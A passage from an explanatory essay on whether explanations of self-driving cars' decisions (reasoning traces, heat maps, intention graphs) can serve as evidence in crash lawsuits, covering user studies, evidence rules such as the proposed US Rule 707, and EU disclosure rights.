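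This is the most promising approach described here, because the training reasons are true of the planner. They may not be true of the trained model, a new network that imitates the planner's text and path, because it can still plan from the images and write the text separately. The reported results measure how close its path comes to the planner's, so they are evidence of functional reasoning. Nobody has yet applied Manalu's edits to the model to see whether its path follows its text. Gao and colleagues also tested it only in simulation, on isolated planned paths, without letting it drive.

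None of the three planners worked well as the only teacher, and one, designed mainly for following other cars and changing lanes, gave average errors above three metres. So the researchers used whichever planner had performed best in each type of scene. Each reason the trained model writes therefore imitates one of three programs with different logic, and a lawyer might reasonably ask which program that was.

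### A trace as evidence

Unlike most explanations given in court, the model's stored trace dates from before the collision, so nobody could have adapted it to the lawsuit. It is good evidence of what the model output at that moment, and some evidence of what the cameras showed. If the trace mentions a cyclist and the car then hits her, the company will struggle to argue that its system had no information about her. The jurors in the Benavides case drew a similar inference from a video of what the car had detected. The weight a trace deserves depends on its subject. Yu and colleagues found 40 of 52 traces about following another vehicle reliable, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes.

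An omission from the trace is much weaker evidence. Under NVIDIA's labelling rules, each label contains at most one decision about speed and one about steering, along with only the factors that influenced them, and immediate causes take priority over background conditions. A model trained on these labels leaves out most of the scene. The experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* also used only two cameras, both facing forward. A model with only those cameras could not have written about the cyclist behind the braking car, so her absence from the trace wouldn't show that it had evaluated the risk to her and rated the stop acceptable.

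The court can't infer from the trace alone that the stated reason caused the car to brake. To test this, an expert would have to rerun the decision with a changed reason and see whether the car still stopped. The expert would need the stored input and weights, and also the random numbers from the original run, because these models choose both the text and the car's path partly at random. Without those numbers, a rerun might produce a different reason for the same stop.

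Some of these models also answer questions, so a lawyer might ask one what it would have done in a different situation. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general ones on more than 7,000 questions about causes in street scenes, including whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered well were no more likely to plan the right path for the changed situation. A model's answer that it would have stopped for a cyclist therefore wouldn't show that the car would have stopped.

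The sentence "Stop for the child entering our lane" would still be persuasive to a jury, because everyone accepts that reason for braking hard. It would also be false, and the cyclist's lawyer could present it as the company's own record of a mistake. The company could cite the studies above to argue that such sentences are unreliable, but it would then have trouble relying on a more favorable trace in its next case.

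## Whom explanations are designed for and tested on

A juror can read a reasoning trace without help but would need an expert to explain a heat map or a set of Shapley values, because machine learning researchers devised those two methods mainly to study their own models. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) warned early on that researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They borrowed this complaint from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had written that programmers design products for themselves and compared this to inmates running an asylum.

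Miller and colleagues' evidence was a quick survey of the reading list for a 2017 workshop. Of 17 relevant papers, four evaluated their work using data on how people behave, and only one based its method on research into how people explain things to each other. They called the survey "merely illustrative" but thought it reflected the field.

Research on human explanation would have helped with the car that stopped for a plastic sheet. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. The injured cyclist wants to know why the car braked hard instead of slowing gently. "It detected something in the road" doesn't answer her question, because that would have been true in either case. A heat map might also look much the same in both cases.

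Miller and colleagues also report that people prefer simple explanations to more likely ones, to a degree the evidence doesn't justify. They suggest that designers use this preference, since people may find a simpler explanation easier to understand and accept. A simple explanation may suit a passenger, but a court has to worry that jurors will accept one that is wrong.

Companies' use of explanations was consistent with Miller's argument. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations and found that most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them for debugging. Engineers received the explanations in five of the paper's eight examples, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three, so none went to the people affected by the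 decisions.

All eight organisations judged their explanations by mathematical measures. Three used completeness, which tests whether the scores given to each input add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. SHAP explanations pass this test by design, but passing it doesn't establish whether a car would have braked if the pedestrian hadn't been there.

The interviewees had reasons for not showing explanations to the public. The explanations often conflicted with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a meaningless correlation. Some took too long to compute, and some could have helped an outsider reconstruct private data. The interviews are several years old, but *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of engineers who build news recommenders, still cites them as evidence that engineers use explanation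 tools mainly for debugging.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how many papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers in the field. A narrower search for terms that suggested human evaluation left 253. They read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the 18,254, included some kind of study with people. The other 109 used the terms without testing their explanations on anyone.

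The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and required "human", "user" or a close variant to come just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It would count a paper that mentioned a "user evaluation", but not one that mentioned only a "user study", "evaluation with users" or "40 participants". It would miss *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), whose abstract reports two studies with 54 and 382 people.

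The 0.7 per cent figure also rests on the assumption that none of the 18,001 papers outside the narrower search tested anything on people, and nobody read those papers to check. Some of them probably had no new explanation to test, because the broad search would have picked up papers that apply an existing method to a scientific problem.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the figure would be only 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five included an evaluation with users. For papers that propose new methods, one in five is a safer estimate than one in 140, but still low for a field that promises to make AI understandable.

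Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues did find were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others had participants compare an explanation with an obviously worse one, or simply asked whether they thought it was explainable, which someone can say yes to without having understood anything.

### Confidence without understanding

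Even data scientists often misread explanations designed for them. In the 2020 study *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted people's incomes and a tool for explaining it. Five used SHAP, and six used charts from a simpler kind of model that people can read directly. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under three names.

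In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favor using the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, though more experienced participants did this less. This was partly because they trusted the tools for being publicly available and producing charts. When an expert witness presents such a chart, the court has reason to ask how well the witness understands it.

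In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested people recruited online, who are closer to jurors. The researchers built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7 per cent accurate, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been 94.8 per cent accurate.

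The 83 participants each looked at eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about who had made the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's grades and other attributes, and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model worked. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the others. They also trusted it more than the group that saw the least. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule.

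A company could do something similar after a crash without saying anything false. It could show the jury the car's sensor count, its accuracy at detecting pedestrians and an attractive reconstruction of the street, none of which would explain why the car braked. The experiment is small and concerns exam candidates, but it shows that checking an explanation for errors isn't enough.

Other work suggests that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people performed best when the AI was wrong in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) is more encouraging. It studied AI-assisted question answering rather than driving, and found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased "appropriate switching", roughly changing one's decision when that was right, by 12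 per cent. Participants could compare these explanations with the evidence, so jurors may likewise do better with an explanation that points to a particular moment in the video than with one that describes the car in general.

### What people ask a self-driving car

Much of the research on lay people and self-driving cars treats them as passengers. In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) argues that passengers would struggle to get a clear message from a heat map. Omeiza studied 101 people to find out what explanations passengers needed, and recorded how safe another 39 felt during simulated rides. That feeling matters to companies that sell rides, but it has no bearing on whether a car was right to brake.

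Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, let people ask their own questions. Seventeen licensed drivers each watched six half-minute videos filmed through a windscreen. Two showed crashes, two showed near-crashes and two were uneventful. Humans were driving, but the researchers presented the car as self-driving. After each video, participants could type questions to the car, and a hidden researcher typed the answers. Participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups. The last column below gives a rough idea of what someone would need to answer them.

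| What people wanted | Share of questions | Example | Needed for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's situation and condition | 15.5% | "Was the light green when you turned?" | Sensor data, a map, system checks |
| To check or diagnose what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" | A log, and sometimes a rerun |
| To contest a decision | 18.5% | "What made you think it was safe to go over the speed limit?" | A reason and a standard of driving |
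| To regain trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Do you think you could have done anything to avoid the crash?" | What-if tests, damage reports |
| To learn what the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Is this sort of near-crash a common occurrence with these vehicles?" | Test results, fleet records |

The questions that contest a decision are the closest to those a lawyer would ask, and they call for a justification as well as an explanation. Participants also treated the car as a single driver, although answering their questions might require information from several parts of its software. They typically asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one, and a heat map or a fixed paragraph of text doesn't allow for follow-ups.

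The percentages would probably differ in another setting. Four of the six videos showed a crash or near-crash, and nine of the 17 participants were over 50. All 17 were asking as passengers, and an injured cyclist would have less interest in regaining trust.

In a second study, Molaei and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's answers improved people's scores on quizzes about videos of crashes and near-crashes. They divided 83 new participants into four groups. People who got no explanation had a median score of 56.7. Those who could question the chatbot scored 58.3, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A written account raised the median to 65.1, and people who had both the account and the chatbot had the same median.

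The written account had an unfair advantage, because the researchers based both it and the quiz on the same expert notes about each video. The chatbot had those notes too, and answered questions about the videos correctly about 95 per cent of the time. But people who had only the chatbot asked about the events they had seen in just 42 per cent of their questions. They may not have known what to ask, and an injured person entitled to question a car company could have the same difficulty.

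Neither the account nor the chatbot drew on the workings of any driving software. In one exchange, the chatbot said the car had got too close to the vehicle in front because its attention was on communication. Presumably the human driver had been on the phone. That is an ordinary reason for a human driver to nearly crash, but it makes little sense for a self-driving car.

### Explaining a car by its purpose

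People readily explain a car's behaviour by what it was trying to do. A *teleological*, or purpose-based, explanation gives the aim of an action, as in "the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross". A *mechanistic* explanation describes what led to the action, such as the car detecting pedestrians. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have happened under different conditions, such as the car driving on if the pedestrians hadn't been there.

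Gyevnar and colleagues compared these by having people write explanations for each other. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls out from behind a truck, followed by a child. The 54 writers each watched seven animations and answered four prompts, which asked for a plain description, a purpose, an influence on the car, and a change to the scene that would have made the car act differently. The researchers told half of the writers that the blue car drove itself.

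Another 382 people then rated 986 of these explanations, which excluded the plain descriptions. They rated answers to the purpose and influence prompts slightly higher than counterfactual ones. Regardless of the prompt, the best predictor of a high rating was how far readers thought the explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions. One of the best-rated explanations was that the car had acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe. Telling the writers that the car drove itself made no detectable difference to the ratings.

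This is awkward for the law, because the but-for test takes the form that the raters liked least. However, Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment with a simple program that judged whether someone was over the drink-driving limit, where people preferred this form ("if the person had drunk 3 units") to a statement of the cause. They suggest that people may think differently about a complex system like a car, which people treat as having aims of its own.

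They also point to counterfactuals that change the car's action rather than the scene, such as "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians." This explains the purpose of the stop. A lawyer defending a hard stop would probably use this form, and the cyclist's lawyer could reply that the car would have run over a plastic sheet.

People rated how satisfying, complete and detailed they found each explanation. Their ratings couldn't establish whether any explanation was faithful, because the blue car was an animation and there was no driving software to check it against. An explanation about pedestrian safety might have scored just as well if a real car had stopped because of a faulty sensor.

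### Inferring a purpose from recorded drives

A trained network contains no written purpose, just as it contains no written rule, so someone has to infer one from how the car behaves. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, do this without looking inside the driving system at all. They used 830 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, with labels that people had added for pedestrians, vehicles and other objects. The method works like this:

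1. A program describes each half-second with eleven features, including the car's speed, its position in the lane, and whether a crosswalk or a pedestrian is ahead.
2. It labels what the car did next, such as braking or turning left.
3. It builds a graph in which each distinct description is a point, and the arrows between points record how often each action led from one to another.
4. The researchers write a list of possible "desires". Each consists of a set of situations and the actions that would fulfil the desire there. For letting a pedestrian cross, the situation is a moving car with a crosswalk and a pedestrian ahead, and the action is braking or stopping.
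5. For each situation *s* and desire *d*, the program adds up the probabilities of all the routes through the graph that end with the desire fulfilled:

*I_d(s) = Σ P(route from s that fulfils d)*

If the total is at least 0.5, the program attributes that intention to the car. Suppose that 60 per cent of cars approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk braked at once, and half of the other 40 per cent braked when they got closer. The total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the program would report that a car in this situation intends to let the pedestrian cross.

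Montese and colleagues could attribute at least one intention to the car 75.7 per cent of the time, and expected it to fulfil an attributed intention 92.0 per cent of the time. Most of these intentions were lane keeping. They attributed an intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk only 1.0 per cent of the time, and the car fulfilled it in 83.6 per cent of cases. The list also included unsafe desires, such as ignoring a stop sign, so the graph can help an investigator find drives in which the car may have broken a rule. An outsider could build such a graph from recordings and maps, without the weights of the company's model.

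The method was much less helpful in the one emergency that the paper examines closely. Another vehicle cut in without signalling, and the car braked. The graph's explanation was that braking furthered a lane change to the left, because it had a 20 per cent chance of raising that intention by 0.008. The researchers hadn't included avoiding a collision in the list of desires, so the program could not give that obvious reason.

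The graph would do no better with the plastic sheet. The paper's definition of lane keeping covers a car moving straight ahead in its lane, and it counts braking as an action that fulfils this desire. The graph could therefore show that the car that stopped hard on a clear street intended to keep its lane, which would be true but wouldn't help the cyclist. Adding "avoid a child" to the list of desires wouldn't solve this, because the features come from human labels, which would record debris where the car may have detected a child.

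More fundamentally, the graph describes what the car usually goes on to do in similar situations. If the car slowed near crosswalks because of queues on the other side, the program's explanation would still be that it slowed to let pedestrians cross. Montese and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on people, but plan to study whether they affect non-experts' trust. Gyevnar's results suggest that people will like the explanations, which makes it more important to check whether they are faithful.

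### What lawyers would need

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest to Lawyers*, begin with what someone has to prove in a claim for damages. Different claims call for different facts:

- *A defective product.* The injured person might need to show that a sensor failed, or that the developers had not trained the system for the conditions in which it was operating. The court may also want to know how often the rest of the fleet fails, and in what situations.
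- *A careless user.* The court has to know when the user was entitled to rely on the system, what information the user had, and whether the user could have overridden it.
- *Causation.* Somebody has to reconstruct the conditions that made the system fail, and show that the producer's or user's breach contributed to the harm.

Courts may also need what Buiten and colleagues call *second-order explanations*, which are accounts of what the system or its maker told users before and during the drive. Tesla's manual was evidence of this kind in the Benavides case. Information given to regulators can also matter.

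A company would find most of this in its test reports, training records, manuals and fleet statistics, and very little of it in a heat map. Buiten and colleagues accept that a court won't always need a detailed account of what happened inside the system. But they want producers to explain how they dealt with its unpredictability, so that nobody can escape liability by saying "It's Artificial Intelligence, so we don't know".

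They also suggest that a court could consider a system's opacity when deciding whether the system was defective, if a reasonable and more explainable design was available. Waymo and Tesla both moved away from more readable designs partly because those designs drove worse, which would give them a serious reply. A court would then have to decide how much safety it is reasonable to give up for an explanation, and the injured person might have been better off with the safer car.

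The paper is a research plan based on legal reasoning and reports no tests with lawyers. There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers gave judges, mock jurors or law students an explanation from a driving system and measured whether it helped them reach a sound decision.

The existing experiments deal mostly with attitudes to the cars. Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, ran one study on fault and another on damages, and concluded that judges are biased against self-driving vehicles. According to a summary on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, such vehicles will be judged more harshly than conventional ones. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a randomised experiment that added a new condition in March 2026, has participants act as mock judges in six accident cases. It varies the information they get about the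 law's role in preventing accidents, but not about the car's reasons. Nobody yet knows whether a faithful explanation would make judges less harsh towards a car that had driven well, or whether a merely plausible one would soften their judgment of a car that had driven badly just as much.

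## Explanations as evidence in a dispute

An engineer who makes a heat map to find a fault wants the map to be accurate. Once the cyclist who ran into the back of the company's car has sued, the company may instead want a map that helps its case. A bright patch on the plastic sheet would support its claim that the car stopped for something that looked like a child, while a bright patch on the shadow underneath would help the cyclist. The company holds the network, the stored images and the software that makes the maps, so its engineers can try several methods before its lawyers decide which result to show the court.

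In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call debugging a *cooperative* context because everyone involved wants the most informative explanation. A context is *adversarial* if the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Their standard example is a bank that has refused a loan and must explain its decision to a customer who suspects discrimination. The bank knows that the customer may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has no incentive to reveal how its system really works. Bordt and colleagues argue that most situations in which people request explanations are adversarial, and a crash lawsuit is certainly one of them.

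### Choosing among honest answers

If there were one correct explanation, an opponent could check the company's version against it. Bordt and colleagues argue that for a complicated network no such thing exists, because every method builds in assumptions and several sets of assumptions are reasonable. The company can then pick whichever reasonable explanation suits it, without anyone having to lie. Four choices affect the result:

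- *The method.* The researchers trained a model to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied four methods to the same prediction. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while a method called DiCE gave the most to capital gains.
- *Its settings.* LIME's scores depend on how many altered copies of the input it makes, and on how much less a copy counts as it becomes less like the original.
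- *The model.* Two models trained on records of diabetes patients agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model that was 96 per cent accurate were hard to tell from its explanations of the same kind of model trained on random labels.
- *The reference data.* SHAP compares an input with other examples. In an invented dataset with two groups, comparing a member of one group with that group alone, instead of with everyone, moved almost all the importance from one feature to another.

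Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if ..." leave a lender just as much room to choose which factors to mention. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such statements for each applicant in a set of German credit records. A bank could truthfully mention an applicant's savings and leave out her age. Fewer than half of the statements that were true of one model were also true of another model that had made the same decision.

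All these experiments used tables with at most 30 columns, and none involved images or driving. A camera image has millions of inputs, and Bordt and colleagues say that with many inputs, two methods can give entirely different explanations. Other researchers have shown that a company can also manipulate explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

Bordt and colleagues note that someone who needs to keep another person's trust over many exchanges has an incentive to be accurate. A robotaxi company has this incentive with its regulator, which it depends on for as long as it operates, as Cruise learned when it lost its permits. The company has more reason to pick a convenient explanation for the injured cyclist, whom it will probably meet only once.

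### If a neutral expert chooses the method

If the judge appoints an independent expert who records the method, settings and reference images before anyone runs the analysis, the company can no longer run several analyses and present the map that suits it best. The company did choose the network, but it almost certainly did not train the network with this plastic sheet in mind.

Fixing the method in advance removes the company's bias but doesn't make the map any more faithful, so the map may still be weak evidence. An equally neutral expert could have chosen another method and got a different map, and nothing would establish which map was right. The map may also depend on behaviour that has nothing to do with driving. Two networks that work differently should get different explanations, so the diabetes result isn't damning in itself. But many methods run the network on altered images, and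 two networks that drive identically on real streets may respond very differently to those images.

The neutral expert must be able to run the network to make or check a map, so she can also test the system directly. Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner in her position to do that and ignore the company's explanations. They say that even with the source code and training data, she could check only whether an explanation is consistent with the model, because there is no correct explanation to find. They concede that nobody yet knows how many legal questions direct testing can answer, and that examining a large system takes staff and money.

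This argument is much weaker against a specific what-if test than against an importance score. If the expert replaces the plastic sheet with bare road and reruns the recording, the car either brakes or drives on. She still has to choose what replaces the sheet, and the company would still like to choose for her. But the cyclist's lawyer can understand that choice and propose a different one, which is much harder to do with a setting inside LIME.

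### How a US court screens expert evidence

In a US federal court, a lawyer would normally present a heat map or a rerun through an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the judge to decide whether the jury may hear that witness. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The text of the rule has included this standard of proof only since 2023. Before then, many courts had treated the conditions as matters for the jury to weigh, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules. Here is what the conditions might mean for the braking car:

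| Condition | Importance map | Simulated rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence will help the judge or jury | The map must bear on a disputed fact, and a bright patch on the sheet doesn't establish that the car would otherwise have driven on | The rerun can address that fact directly |
| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The expert needs the stored images and the exact weights | The expert needs these too, plus any random numbers the model used |
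| The principles and methods are reliable | Tests must show that the method is faithful for this kind of network | The simulator must reproduce the original stop when nobody has changed the scene |
| The expert applied them reliably to the case | The expert must defend the baseline and settings, and show that the method works on similar streets | The edited scene must look realistic, and the result must hold with several replacements for the sheet |

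The map's biggest problem is reliability. A judge may well ask for the method's error rate, but there is no correct map to count errors against, and the results Bilodeau's group got on images would do little to reassure her. A company can measure a simulator's errors more easily, by repeating some of the simulated stops on a test track. However, the judge may hear about these weaknesses only if the other side has an expert who can point them out.

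### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 doesn't clearly apply when a lawyer presents an AI system's output to the jury without an expert. The witness might be an employee who ran the system without knowing how it works. In August 2025 the Advisory Committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The draft applied Rule 702's conditions to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert witness if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments.

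Three of the 59 written comments supported the draft as it stood, while 27 asked for changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Others found the exception vague, objected to the link with Rule 702, or feared that the rule would let lawyers present AI evidence without an expert. Some thought the idea premature. The Department of Justice told the committee it would prefer no rule, because trial judges could already require experts. A federal public defender disagreed, saying that defenders were already seeing such evidence in their cases.

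When the committee met on 7 May 2026, its members preferred a revised draft that refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, drops the exception for instruments and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

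According to a note accompanying the draft, a court should usually find output unreliable if nobody can explain the system that produced it. But an expert could make up for the missing explanation by showing how developers trained the system and that, for example, validation studies found few errors.

The committee decided not to publish the revised draft for comment at that point. It reported this to its parent body, the Standing Committee, for a meeting in early June, and recommended no action on Rule 707 for the time being. It planned to have technologists and trial lawyers examine the draft at its autumn 2026 meeting, together with a draft rule on deepfakes. The committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, pointed out that the deepfake rule could not take effect before December 2028, even if published in the summer of 2026. A version of Rule 707 published a year later could presumably not take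 effect until the end of 2029.

Even then, Rule 707 would apply to few explanations of a car's decision. When an engineer testifies as an expert about a heat map or a rerun, Rule 702 governs instead. Rule 707 could apply if the company had a records clerk produce the car's reasoning trace as proof of why the car braked, because a person would need expertise to testify to that. If the cyclist's lawyer offered the same trace only to prove that the software had written those words, it would probably fall outside the rule, since anyone can read out a log. Needing an expert would be a small burden for the company, which employs plenty of people who understand the system, but the cyclist would have to hire one.

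### Finding an expert and paying for one

Sometimes the leading expert on a system is the person who sells it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a California case in which Dr Perlin, who developed the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, testified for the prosecution. In 2015 the appeal court refused to give the defence the source code, partly because the defence could already assess the program using expert testimony and published studies, much of which Perlin had produced himself.

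A New Jersey court reached the opposite conclusion in 2021, noting that Perlin had written six of the seven validation studies before it. The defence also had a precedent in FST, a similar program whose source code another court had ordered its owner to disclose. An audit of that code found that FST left out some of the DNA data, which tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned of this omission from the program's documentation. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

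Those were criminal cases, but an injured cyclist would face much the same imbalance, because the people who know a driving network best work for the company that built it. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another, so someone who can run a model freely, with enough computing power and the relevant logs, may not need to see inside it. This fits Bordt's advice to test the system directly, though computing power and a person who knows how to use it both cost money.

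The Next Web's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) is more optimistic. In it, Aaron Snoswell, Henry Fraser and Rhyle Simcock of Queensland University of Technology argue that lawyers and technical experts can overcome the opacity of AI by working together. According to Dela Cruz (2022), the three also wrote a research paper in *ACM FAccT 2022* that matches explanation methods to the facts a claimant has to prove in claims for misleading conduct, negligence and unsafe products.

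In an Australian case against Trivago, a hotel booking site that had advertised the best price, the consumer regulator (the ACCC) had to prove how a secret algorithm chose the offer at the top of each listing. The court set disclosure rules that protected Trivago's intellectual property, and each side hired a data scientist. The two experts produced hundreds of pages of analysis and four different versions of the answers, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*.

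The judge nevertheless found that Trivago had misled consumers. The expert evidence established that the algorithm had put a more expensive offer above a cheaper one in 66.8 per cent of listings, according to HWL Ebsworth's *Major ACCC win Federal court rules Trivago mislead customers*. The algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago, as the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* explains. The Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal and in 2022 fined the company 44.7 million Australian dollars.

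Snoswell and his co-authors are right that the court coped, and the ACCC's expert managed without full access to the system. But the experts could largely settle the central question, whether Trivago's advertising was true, by counting. An expert could assess a claim that a car is defective in the same way, by testing the software on a thousand plastic sheets and counting how often it stopped hard. Those counts wouldn't establish whether this car stopped because of the sheet or its shadow. The Trivago case is therefore better evidence that experts can test a system than that they can explain one of its decisions.

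The article concedes that the process "will likely be expensive" but doesn't estimate the cost. The ACCC is a public regulator, but private claimants have to find the money elsewhere. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, advocates and scholars about litigation over automated decisions. They point out that suing may be prohibitively expensive, and that claimants who lose may also have to pay the other side's costs. One interviewee said that such cases have to be profitable enough to attract litigation funders, who pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the damages. A funder might therefore back thousands of car owners with the same complaint, but probably not one cyclist with a broken wrist. Several interviewees liked negligence claims, partly because claimants can win damages without proving what the defendant intended.

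### A British dispute about a bollard

*AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) analyses an invented crash under UK law. A car is driving itself in the rain while its user reads a book. It slows but hits a bollard about ten metres before roadworks, without having warned the user. The manual says not to use the self-driving mode in roadworks, and the insurer declares the user 80 per cent responsible. The user sues both the insurer and the manufacturer.

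Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in an accident caused by an insured car that was driving itself. They don't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but they avoid court only if the insurer accepts the claim. In the example, the manufacturer denies that the car was driving itself and the insurer won't admit it, so the user has to prove it. The car's recorders should show that it was, and that the user got no warning. Pattinson and colleagues think a court would then probably reject the argument about roadworks, and the insurer should pay without anyone having to explain the network.

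The network matters when the court asks whether the manufacturer supplied a car that drove like a careful and competent person. Suppose the manufacturer's expert presents a post-hoc explanation that rain made the car detect the roadworks too late. The user would need another expert to challenge this, and if the system is unique, there may be nobody suitable outside the company. If the user can't afford an expert, the court is more likely to accept the manufacturer's explanation.

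UK courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Pattinson and colleagues point to the Post Office scandal, in which faulty software called Horizon made many sub-postmasters look negligent or dishonest. A person in that position has no simple way to rebut the presumption without access to the computer and the expertise to examine it.

Pattinson and colleagues compare post-hoc explanations to hearsay because such explanations estimate what influenced the network instead of recording what it did. The comparison fits a printed heat map that nobody can check. But hearsay is suspect mainly because the original speaker isn't in court to answer questions, whereas an expert with access to the network can run it repeatedly to test an explanation. A judge could reasonably give more weight to an explanation that the other side had a real chance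 to test.

In the UK, the cyclist who hit the braking car could claim from the car's insurer, which might argue that she had followed too closely and should get less. If the insurer paid, it could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, and the dispute about the network would then be between two companies that can afford experts. Pattinson and colleagues also suggest presuming that a self-driving car is responsible for any crash unless the manufacturer proves otherwise, since the manufacturer already has the data. They acknowledge that this might discourage companies from launching such cars in the UK. Under the present law, if the car's insurer refuses to pay, the claimant has to begin by asking the other side for its records.

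## What the law entitles people to be told

What the cyclist can demand from the company depends on where the crash happened and which law she relies on. Three EU laws and one American procedure look the most promising:

| Rule | Who may ask | What they can get | In what form | Use after a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Articles 15 and 22 | A person about whom an organisation has made a significant decision by purely automated means | The procedure and principles behind the decision | Concise, in plain language | Doubtful, though she can ask for footage of herself |
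| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on certain listed AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 9 | A person suing over a defective product, once the claim looks plausible | Relevant evidence that the defendant has | Easy to understand, if the court orders it | Good, but only for newer cars |
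| US pre-trial discovery | Either side in a lawsuit | Documents, data and sworn testimony | Largely as the company keeps them | Good, with an expert's help |

### A mobile phone contract in Vienna

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation used the data for certain kinds of automated decision, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers debated for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it did.

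An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she couldn't afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the check to her. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her any more, and lost in 2019. It had told her only that its method gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the result of the check.

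The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had told CK enough. She sued again, and this time the court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert said she should get the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said she should also get a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over the year around her own, so that she could check this information.

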